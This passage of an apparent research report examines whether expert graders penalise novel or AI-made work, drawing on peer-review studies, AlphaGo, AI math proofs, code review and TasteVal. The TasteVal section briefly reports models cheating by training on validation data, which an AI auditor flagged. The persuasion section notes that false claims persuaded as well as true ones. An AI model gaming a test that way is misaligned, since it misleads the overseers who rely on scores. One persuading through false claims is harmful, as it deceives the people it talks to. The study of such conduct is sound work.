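Overall, more novel proposals received lower scores. A straight-line estimate puts the most novel proposal about 2.7 points below the least novel, roughly one standard deviation of all the scores. But scores rose with novelty among the less novel proposals, and the penalty fell mainly on the most novel fifth.

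The penalty did not depend noticeably on how close a grader's own research was to the proposal. Boudreau and colleagues argue that averaging more scores would not remove it, because averaging cannot cancel out an error that all the graders share.

The study can't show that the low scores were mistaken. The researchers could not assign novelty at random, and they never learned which proposals would have led to the best research. They controlled for each proposal's topic and length and for its author's publications and citations, but very novel ideas may still fail more often. If so, one might expect graders to disagree more about them, with a few seeing a possible breakthrough. But scores varied no more for novel proposals than for others, which suggests that the graders either saw little chance of a breakthrough or gave it little weight.

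The evidence on how a grader's closeness to the work affects scores is stronger, because graders were randomly assigned to proposals. Graders whose own work was closest to a proposal scored it about a point lower than the most distant graders did. Boudreau and colleagues suggest that specialists notice more weaknesses because a proposal's practical problems are harder for outsiders to see than its aims.

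The ranking also depended heavily on which graders decided it. When the researchers ranked the proposals by the closest expert's score alone, the average proposal moved 32 places from its position in the ranking by all graders. The closest experts seemed better at telling strong proposals apart, so specialists may have a higher recognition limit as well as stricter standards.

In evaluations of AI, a score on a fixed scale can therefore fall just because the evaluators recruit more specialized graders. A blind pairwise comparison avoids much of this problem, since a strict grader is strict with both deliverables, but it does not correct for a penalty that applies only to the more novel one.

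### Finished papers and later citations

Citations offer a rough way to see whether novel work was better than its first judges thought. *Bias against novelty in science* (Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, 2016) followed about a million research articles published in 2001. It counted an article as novel if it cited a pair of journals that no earlier article had cited together, and gave more weight to pairs from distant fields. Only 11% of articles were novel by this measure. Articles that scored in the top 1% of their field counted as highly novel.

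Highly novel articles appeared in journals whose impact factor (a measure of how often other researchers cite a journal's recent articles) was 18% lower than for comparable articles. They were less likely than other articles to be among the most cited in their first three years, but more likely from the fourth year on. Over 14 years, their odds of being among the 1% most cited were 40% higher. Moderately novel articles took at least nine years to show an advantage.

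This pattern fits the idea that experts are slow to recognize unfamiliar work, but it doesn't show that journals were wrong to reject any particular article. If an ordinary article has a 1% chance of becoming top-cited, 40% higher odds raise that chance to only about 1.4%. Citations also reflect other researchers' later opinions, so they don't check the journals' decisions against an outcome.

The extra recognition came largely from outside the article's own field. Wang and colleagues take this as a warning against relying on reviewers from a single discipline. Some of the extra recognition may have come simply because an article that combines distant fields interests readers in more of them.

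*Is novel research worth doing?* (Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues, 2022) reached a different conclusion using data that included rejected manuscripts. It covered about 27,000 submissions to 49 journals in the life and physical sciences, including the leading biology journal *Cell*, and also measured novelty by unusual combinations of cited journals. Journals accepted the most novel fifth of manuscripts 5.9 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth. The average acceptance rate was 32%.

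Editors were mainly responsible for this preference for novelty. Across the journals with data on reviews, outside reviewers' recommendations were not strongly related to novelty. Among manuscripts with equally favorable reviews, editors accepted the most novel fifth 7 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth, and at *Cell* the difference was 18 points. Grading AI work is more like reviewing than editing, because graders judge quality and don't have to fill a journal with surprising results. The reviewers' lack of a general penalty for novelty is therefore the most relevant finding for graders.

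The data include only manuscripts that some journal eventually published, and about half of *Cell*'s rejected submissions are missing. If the missing manuscripts were unusually novel, the real preference for novelty would be smaller or might not exist.

The two studies of journals can both be right. Researchers may submit novel papers to less prominent journals from the start, which would produce the lower impact factors even if no journal discriminated against novelty.

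Teplitskiy and colleagues also describe Gross and Bergstrom's theory of why proposals and finished papers might fare differently. In this theory, reviewers initially doubt surprising ideas, and a proposal contains little to overcome that doubt, while a finished paper contains results. Even unbiased reviewers could then reject surprising proposals and accept surprising papers.

Professional deliverables include both kinds of work. A market summary that cites the pension rule and shows that prices moved the same morning resembles a finished paper. A memo that recommends an unusual strategy is closer to a proposal, because its author can't show how the strategy would turn out. If the theory is right, models that give unconventional advice will lose more marks on strategy memos than on analyses that contain their own evidence.

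Teplitskiy and colleagues' data also suggest that a deliverable with unusual elements will do better if the rest of it is conventional. Manuscripts that mostly cited common combinations of journals had an acceptance rate 20 points higher than the least conventional ones, though *Cell* was an exception. Papers that combined a few unusual elements with a conventional core generally did best.

### Which experts accept novel work

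The kind of expertise a grader has may matter as much as the amount. *Beyond feasibility filters* (2026) reports a field experiment in which 354 people rated 101 robotic arm designs for NASA's Astrobee robot. Compared with single-field experts, graders whose expertise spanned several relevant fields rated the designs as more novel and about equally feasible. Experts from neighboring fields rated them higher on both.

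The working paper *When Does Project Feasibility Drive Technological Innovation* (2023) also covers 101 robotic arm designs from a NASA challenge. It found that experts in a single field tended to prefer more feasible and less novel designs. This was less true of those with broader expertise. Preferring feasible designs can be sensible, since an arm that can't be built is useless however original it is. The ratings alone don't show which group would have picked the arm that worked best.

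Other research links expertise to greater openness. *Do you see what I see?* describes an experiment in which expertise helped people recognize and select novel ideas, while being a decision-maker made them less likely to do so. Expertise also helped decision-makers less than others in selecting ideas. A study of a company's idea platform supported the opposing effects of expertise and role.

The wording of graders' instructions could affect how they grade unfamiliar work. An expert who is asked to choose the better of two memos risks nothing if her choice is unusual. If the instructions ask whether she would send the memo to a client, she may start to think like a decision-maker and prefer the safer one. Evaluators could test this by giving two groups of graders the same deliverables but different instructions.

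### Prose that reads like a machine's

Graders who suspect that AI produced a deliverable may mark it down for that reason, even if nothing in it is unconventional. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, compared AI and human fiction and creative nonfiction. They asked 28 writers from leading US graduate programs to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors, such as Margaret Atwood and Han Kang. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions and example passages.

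The researchers also *fine-tuned* GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared AI and human passages without knowing which was which. None of the writers judged their own work, and readers could not declare a tie. The win rates in the table for the prompted models were calculated from the published odds ratios.

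| AI passages | Quality | Win rate among trained writers | Win rate among general readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted models | Overall writing | 27% | 57% |
| Prompted models | Match to the author's style | 29% | 51% |
| Fine-tuned models | Overall writing | 58% | 70% |
| Fine-tuned models | Match to the author's style | 74% | 80% |

The trained writers clearly rejected the prompted models' prose but preferred the fine-tuned models' prose to their peers'. As in translation, experts don't automatically favor work from their own profession when they can't tell who did it.

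It is harder to tell why the trained writers rejected the prompted prose. An automated detector flagged 97% of the prompted passages as AI-generated, compared with 3% of the fine-tuned ones and none of the human ones. The writers were much less likely to choose prompted passages that the detector flagged strongly. Since the detector separated prompted passages from human writing so well, this result may partly be the same finding as the writers' preference for human work.

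Chakrabarty and colleagues estimate that clichés account for about 16% of the link between the detector's score and the writers' choices, and that adding two other features of style raises this to about 25%. Disliking clichés is a fair literary judgment. The rest of the link could come from real faults that the researchers didn't measure or from a dislike of anything that sounds like a chatbot.

The general readers did not penalize passages for being detectable as AI, yet fine-tuning still raised the AI's win rate for overall writing by 13 points among them. Better prose therefore probably explains some of the 31-point rise among trained writers too. The other 18 points could be due to the writers' greater ability to spot clichés, or to a penalty that disappeared along with the signs of AI. The comparison is rough because the fine-tuned models covered fewer authors and were all based on GPT-4o.

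A cleaner test would show two groups of graders the same memo, labeled as a person's work for one group and as AI's for the other, so that any systematic difference in grades would come from the label. In *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* (2023), Horton, White and Iyengar found that people value art less when it is labeled as AI-made. The effect on professional work could be smaller, because people may care more about who made a painting than about who made a spreadsheet. An AI label can also make people more deferential, as Goulas and colleagues found when they showed Greek teachers a harsh score labeled as AI's.

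Chakrabarty and colleagues ran every comparison blind, so their study doesn't show how a label would have affected their readers. Blinding removes the effect of a label only if graders can't guess the source, and GDPval's graders sometimes could.

When graders guess which work came from AI, their guesses can distort the trend in scores as well as their level. In the formal model, an AI model of quality 1 wins 76% of comparisons. If 60% of graders recognize its work as AI-made and mark it down by half a unit of quality, it wins only 69%. A later model of the same quality that nobody recognizes would win 76%, and its developers could mistake the higher score for better work. Evaluators can check for this by asking graders, after each verdict, which deliverable they think came from AI and how confident they are.

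### Moves that looked like mistakes

Games can show more clearly whether an unfamiliar choice was sound, because they have a winner. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games of Go, a board game about surrounding territory, against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its 37th move in the second game astonished the experts watching. Some thought the move must be a glitch, according to Quartz's *It's not a human move*. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* reports that the professional commentator Michael Redmond took it for a transmission error.

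AlphaGo won the game. The next day, Redmond told the American Go E-Journal that the move had surprised him and called the program's play exquisite. He said one of the programmers had looked into the move and found that its chance of being played was about one in ten thousand. The move had apparently scored poorly when AlphaGo relied on recognizing familiar patterns, and the program chose it only after searching through possible continuations.

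A grader who had to score the move within a minute might well have marked it as a blunder. Redmond changed his mind within a day, but by then he had seen the rest of the game and knew who had won. Graders of a strategy memo have to score it without seeing how the strategy turns out.

Even a win doesn't prove that a particular move was good. In Redmond's view, Lee had a good chance until the middle of the game and then played a few weak moves, so AlphaGo might have won even if the move was bad. Similarly, a company can prosper even if the plan it followed included a bad recommendation.

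Experts would also be wrong to assume that every strange move by a strong program is brilliant. Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) records that AlphaGo made a mistake at move 79 of the fourth game and lost, so an expert who had learned from move 37 to trust the program would have been wrong there. In the fifth game, its 48th move looked to Redmond like a similar mistake, though according to the post it could have been creative and effective. AlphaGo won that game and took the match 4–1.

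### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Experts may get better at recognizing unfamiliar ideas by studying them. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tested this with four chess grandmasters who had held world championship titles (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025). AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any person.

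The researchers searched AlphaZero's internal calculations for patterns behind its plans. They kept those that a weaker version of the program could learn from examples and that described AlphaZero's games better than they described human games. They then found chess positions that illustrated each pattern. The grandmasters first chose moves in some of these positions, then studied AlphaZero's moves and its planned continuations, and finally chose moves in new positions based on the same patterns.

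| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 25% | 47% |

In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke the opponent into moving a pawn, then retreated it to that square. The pawn move exposed the opponent's king, which allowed AlphaZero to give up its queen a few moves later and still have the better position. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would have lost. A player who judged the sacrifice by the usual values of the pieces would have called it a blunder, which such sacrifices usually are.

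The grandmasters described some of AlphaZero's ideas as clever and others as "not natural". They could evidently appreciate plans they had failed to find, which supports Leike's view that experts can recognize work beyond their own. But they knew the plans came from a program that plays better than they do, which may have made them more generous. Schut and colleagues did not include a blind test, so the study provides little evidence of how the grandmasters would have graded the same ideas from an unknown player.

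The improvement is also uncertain. The study had only four players, the new positions may have been easier, and no comparison group practiced on ordinary positions. The grandmasters may only have learned to look for stranger moves. A position counted as solved if the player chose AlphaZero's move. This is probably a good standard given the program's strength, but it doesn't prove that the move was best.

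If the result holds, a grader's ability to recognize good unfamiliar work depends partly on what she receives along with it. Each grandmaster saw the moves that would follow, so he could check how an odd choice worked out. A model that submits an unusual financial plan could similarly include the calculation that led to it and the results of the conventional alternative. Graders would also need time to study this material, and a few minutes per deliverable, which is all some evaluations allow, isn't enough.

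### Checking graders' reasons

Graders' written comments can help evaluators tell a penalty for unfamiliar work from a fair complaint. *Beyond feasibility filters* used people and a language model to analyze 3,007 comments on the robotic-arm designs. The comments suggested that graders first asked whether a design could work and then considered how it might be improved. If graders of AI work follow the same two steps, an unusual deliverable could fail at the first step before anyone considers its merits.

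GDPval's graders also explained their choices, but the published categories, such as factual errors and broken formatting, do not distinguish real errors from sound decisions that graders mistook for errors. To tell them apart, evaluators would have to check whether each reported error exists. Suppose they collect 100 conventional and 100 unusual deliverables that an outcome check has shown to be correct. If graders report errors in 5% of the conventional deliverables and 20% of the unusual ones, all of those reports are false, and the 15-point difference is good evidence that graders penalize unfamiliar work.

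The evaluators could then rewrite the unusual deliverables more clearly, without changing their content, and give them to new graders. If the graders made fewer false reports, unclear writing probably caused some of the original ones. The evaluators could also label the same deliverables as AI work for some graders and human work for others, to measure the effect of stated origin.

Similar checks would be useful for AI judges that compare work with a reference answer or a human baseline. For example, the developers of the AI judge that ranked post-edited translations above those written from scratch could test whether it penalizes freer wording. They could give it pairs of translations that annotators consider equally accurate, one close to the usual machine wording and the other freer.

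## Expert verdicts compared with proofs, tests and later outcomes

When two graders disagree, only an outcome check can show which is right, or that both are wrong. The strictest such check is a formal proof in mathematics. Others include software tests, completed experiments and charitable donations. Each check measures only part of what makes work good, and experts have found real faults in work that passed.

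### Proofs

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an internal model. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). If each group counts as one problem, the model made progress on about 9% of the 4,000. Measuring that rate doesn't require a human baseline, and better models could score much higher.

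The next day, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a wrong sign had undermined the reasoning in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45% of the manuscripts came with code in the proof-checking language Lean, but that these three did not. The published code therefore can't have exposed the error. A human or AI reader may have noticed it, or someone may have found it while trying to formalize the proof.

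Three withdrawals in a day are a poor guide to how many errors remain, because nobody could have read all the manuscripts in that time. About 400 manuscripts had no Lean code, and checking them at 20 hours each would take one mathematician 8,000 hours, or about four years of full-time work. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Checking these proofs by hand may well take longer than producing them did. Checking is usually faster than producing, but here that depends on having a formal version.

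When a manuscript includes Lean code, mathematicians can let the computer check the steps of the proof, but they still have to confirm that the code states the right theorem. Xena gives a short version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks correct but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove that version, so mathematicians would discover the mistake. A mistake that made a theorem easier to prove would be more dangerous, because the computer would accept a proof of the wrong statement.

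Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 have code that does not state the manuscript's main theorem. One manuscript presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary. OpenAI had never said that the code covered every main result. Xena's author also notes that many of the manuscripts have not yet undergone all the necessary tests, but has no reason to expect failures.

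Even reading the statement can take a lot of work. The company Axiom recently formalized the classification of finite simple groups, and the theorem's statement rests on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the classification. Still, a specialist could read the 5,600 lines in a reasonable time, and they are a small fraction of the 250,000 lines that the file imports.

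Experts have also found faults that proof checkers don't test for. In August 2026, OpenAI published machine-checked proofs for ten open problems. According to Vidmar's *OpenAI Solved 10 Open Math Problems for $2,000* (2026), two mathematicians recognized their own arguments in the proofs, uncited. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that it takes responsibility for the results' correctness and meets the standards expected of human mathematicians. The dispute did not affect the proofs' correctness, but judging whether they gave proper credit required knowledge of the literature.

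The release makes it possible to test how well mathematicians judge proofs they could not have found, which none of this evidence measures. Researchers could take manuscripts whose main theorems Lean has confirmed, insert an error into half of them, and send them all to referees without the code. If the referees accepted most of the sound proofs and rejected most of the altered ones, their recognition limit would be well above their ability to produce such work. If they rejected sound proofs more often when the method was unusual, that would be direct evidence of a penalty for unfamiliar work.

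### Code that passes its tests

Software tests are a weaker check than proofs because they cover only the cases someone thought to test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has twice compared test results with expert review.

In 2025, METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from open-source projects. The model's code passed the human-written tests 38% of the time, but reviewers found none of it ready to merge into the project. Code that passed often lacked documentation or adequate tests of its own, or was poorly written. Getting it ready would have taken another 20 to 30 minutes on average, about a third of the time an experienced developer needs for the whole task.

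In a larger 2026 study by METR, four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 changes written by AI agents for three projects in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark. They would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the benchmark's tests.

The maintainers were not perfectly consistent, so METR also had them review human-written changes that their projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these. If they accepted 34% of the AI changes that passed the tests, the adjusted rate would be 50% (34 divided by 68). This estimates how many AI changes they would accept if they never rejected work that their project had once approved. The adjustment assumes that the maintainers were as likely to reject good AI code as good human code.

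Some of the rejected changes failed at their main purpose or broke other parts of the program, and the tests did not detect these faults. In these cases the experts were right. Other objections concerned code quality, on which competent maintainers differ. To find out whether those objections were sound, researchers would have to merge some of the rejected code and see how much trouble it caused over the following years.

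These studies are good evidence that experts can still add information to an outcome check, but they don't show that this will last. The agents date from 2024 and 2025, and much of their code was below professional standard. Faults are easiest to see in such code. The agents also couldn't revise their code after a review, as a human developer normally would. A maintainer might have much less to add when the code is better than her own.

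### Research ideas before and after someone tries them

METR's reviewers were stricter than the tests. Experts who grade research ideas can err in the other direction, by giving high scores to ideas that fail when somebody tries them.

In 2024, Chenglei Si and colleagues at Stanford University had 49 researchers write ideas for projects on language models and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet generate ideas on the same topics. A model rewrote all the ideas in a uniform style to hide their source, and 79 researchers reviewed 49 ideas from each group. On a 10-point scale, the AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. The AI ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility, 6.34 against 6.61, but that difference was not statistically significant.

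In a 2025 follow-up, Si and two colleagues recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each one an idea to carry out, 24 from the AI and 19 from people. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours on the idea and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing the idea's source. Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The AI's advantage disappeared, and the human ideas scored slightly higher on several measures.

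Reviewers of the original proposals had apparently credited the AI ideas with merits that did not hold up in an experiment. In Boudreau and colleagues' study, by contrast, graders gave very novel medical proposals low scores, which may or may not have been fair. The AI ideas also fared worse once they had results, which runs against Gross and Bergstrom's theory that surprising work should gain more than other work once it has results to support it.

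The follow-up is only partly an outcome check. The experiments produced real results, but experts still scored them, and they may have judged a weak paper harshly even when its idea was good. Forty-three short papers are also too few to show which group contains the rare idea that changes a field. But the study gives evaluators a reason to be careful with high marks for untried recommendations. A memo proposing an unusual strategy could win a blind comparison for the same reason the AI ideas did.

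### Experiments scored by their results

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) uses a script instead of graders. It tests how well a model or a person designs experiments and interprets the results on eight AI research tasks, such as choosing data for training a language model. The test-taker describes each experiment in words, and a fixed AI agent, based on Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single H100 processor and reports back. The script then scores the final product on test data that the test-taker never sees.

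The researchers recruited 24 experts, at least two per task, and used the best expert attempt on each task as the human baseline. Experts and models each had up to 40 hours of computing time. The main measure is a *compute multiplier*. If the best expert reaches a certain score after 40 hours and a model reaches it after 20, the model's multiplier is 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, so it was more than twice as efficient as the best expert, at about a thirtieth of the cost. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the lead could be slight or very large. The comparison was demanding in some ways, because the experts were specialists and the researchers had paid them to study the literature first. But the experts could not use AI to design experiments, as many researchers now would. The agent that ran the experiments was also a Claude model, and it may have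 followed another Claude model's instructions more easily than a person's.

An expert baseline can limit an evaluation even when there are no graders. A model that takes 10 hours to match the expert's final score gets a multiplier of 4, whether it then stops improving or doubles the score. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare the newest models with Claude Opus 5 and convert the result into a multiplier relative to the expert. If a new model were 1.5 times as efficient as Opus 5, and Opus 5 were 1.2 times as efficient as the expert, the new model's multiplier would be 1.8. Patwardhan and colleagues proposed replacing the baseline in a similar way for GDPval, but on TasteVal the comparison doesn't depend on anyone's ability to recognize the better work.

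Jaffe and Sherburn also use a second measure that compares final scores and ignores how quickly a model reached them. By this measure, the best models' results relative to the expert have doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023, with no sign of acceleration. The compute multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Neither figure depends on a grader's judgment, but a reader could infer steady progress from the first and a sudden speedup from the second.

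A script also can't detect whether a high score came from a permitted method, so someone still has to check how the work was done, as with code that passes its tests. After each run, an AI auditor read the records and looked for cheating, and the researchers confirmed every case it flagged. The most common violation was training on the validation data, which models were supposed to use only to check their progress. The auditor flagged none of the final submissions from Opus 5.5 or the other leading models.

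### Persuasion measured in donations

Advocacy is open-ended work that experts often judge, as when a panel of judges decides a debate. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) instead measured what the audience did.

In their last experiment, 2,888 people in the UK had a text conversation with Claude Opus 4.6, with one of 18 professional canvassers, or, in a control group, with a chatbot about an unrelated subject. Each person then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised over £800,000. People gave 6.6 pence more than the control group after talking to a canvasser and 21.3 pence more after talking to the model.

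In earlier experiments, the researchers measured how far conversations moved people's views on political issues. The model also beat 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, even though the debaters helped choose the issues and spent about eight hours preparing. The text format clearly favored the model, which wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the model to a similar length and speed, it did no better than coached debaters.

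Forty-three of the debaters returned for coaching, in which they studied the model's instructions and saw what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. Afterwards they made 54% more factual claims per conversation, so they had evidently noticed part of what made the model effective. But they became only one percentage point more persuasive, which could easily be chance. They may have recognized better work but been unable to produce it at typing speed, as one would expect from Leike's view.

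However, nobody asked experts to grade these conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues could have shown canvassers pairs of transcripts and asked which one had raised more money. If the canvassers had picked their colleagues' conversations, comparing their answers with the donations would have shown a serious error in expert judgment. In both this study and TasteVal, a model outperformed experts. A panel of expert graders might have missed this, but neither study tested whether one would.

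Donations also didn't measure the accuracy of a persuader's claims, and an expert might have marked down false ones. Across the political conversations, people could hardly tell accurate claims from false ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with the audience's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. A grader with time to check the facts could reject a conversation that had succeeded by misleading people. Money raised is a fair test of fundraising, but a charity would also want to know whether its fundraisers' claims were true.

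### GDPval gains and use at work

Evaluators of professional work most want to know whether a model with a higher score is more useful at work. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) looks for a connection in data from the company's business customers. Its economists calculated how much GPT-5.6 had improved on GDPval for each of 19 kinds of department, such as engineering or sales, and compared these gains with growth in the share of each department's requests that went to OpenAI's most capable models.

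The correlation between departments' gains on GDPval and the growth in their use was 0.34, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026). This link is weak, since squaring the correlation shows that differences in GDPval gains account for about 12% of the variation in growth.

With only 19 departments, the link could also be due to chance. If they were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation would run from about −0.14 to 0.69, which includes zero. A researcher would need around 65 departments to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of this size.

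Even a firm correlation would not establish the cause. A department may use a model more because a manager told staff to, new software made the model easier to access, or staff already liked working with AI. Departments that do a lot of programming might gain on GDPval and increase their use for separate reasons. OpenAI itself says that benchmarks don't account for all the factors that influence use.

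Usage also depends partly on users' opinions of a model. An analyst who can't tell that a new model writes better market summaries has little reason to switch to it, so a recognition limit would weaken the correlation just as it flattens a win rate. A weak correlation could therefore mean that GDPval doesn't measure real improvements, that users don't notice them, or that users notice them but don't need them. Outcomes such as the number of errors clients later found, or the hours a team saved on finished work, would distinguish these explanations better than the number of requests.

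### Work that outcomes can't settle

The consequences of many professional deliverables arrive too late to help an evaluator. The board of the German grocery chain in *EuroExec* wanted its revenue to grow by 20% within five years. By the time it learned whether a memo had given good advice, the model that wrote the memo would be long out of date. Results measured sooner can mislead. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants another £1 and found that talking to either the model or a canvasser had no detectable effect on what they donated. On political issues, the model's effect had shrunk from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9 after a median of ten months.

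Waiting for the outcome doesn't help if other causes also affect it. The grocery chain would see only how its chosen plan turned out in the economy of the next five years. Even with data on a whole country, economists struggle to isolate the effect of AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that AI's effect on US productivity growth appears small so far, and that a recent rise in that growth probably reflects causes older than generative AI. Anyone who judged the models by that rise would probably have given them too much credit.

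Hackenburg and colleagues avoided this problem by randomly assigning people to the model or a canvasser. Companies could do the same with some routine work, but not with a merger, which happens only once. A bank might send clients one of two market summaries at random and count how many in each group call with questions the summary should have answered.

In other cases there may be no outcome to measure, because the deliverable is itself a judgment. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs on which the researchers reported strong confidence. *TASTE* estimates that other researchers would agree with these verdicts 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time.

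The simplest explanation for Fable 5's score of 60% is that it judges proposals worse than researchers do, but the score could also reflect the researchers' own mistakes, because the benchmark counts every disagreement with them as an error. The follow-up by Si and colleagues gives reason to doubt experts' preferences among proposals that nobody has carried out. If the researchers' choices matched the proposals' true merit in only 60% of pairs, a perfect judge would also score 60%. Carrying out both proposals in each pair could show whether this is what happened, but it would take months of work per pair. Some safety research concerns risks from AI systems that don't exist yet, so nobody can now run the experiments that would show which of those proposals are better.
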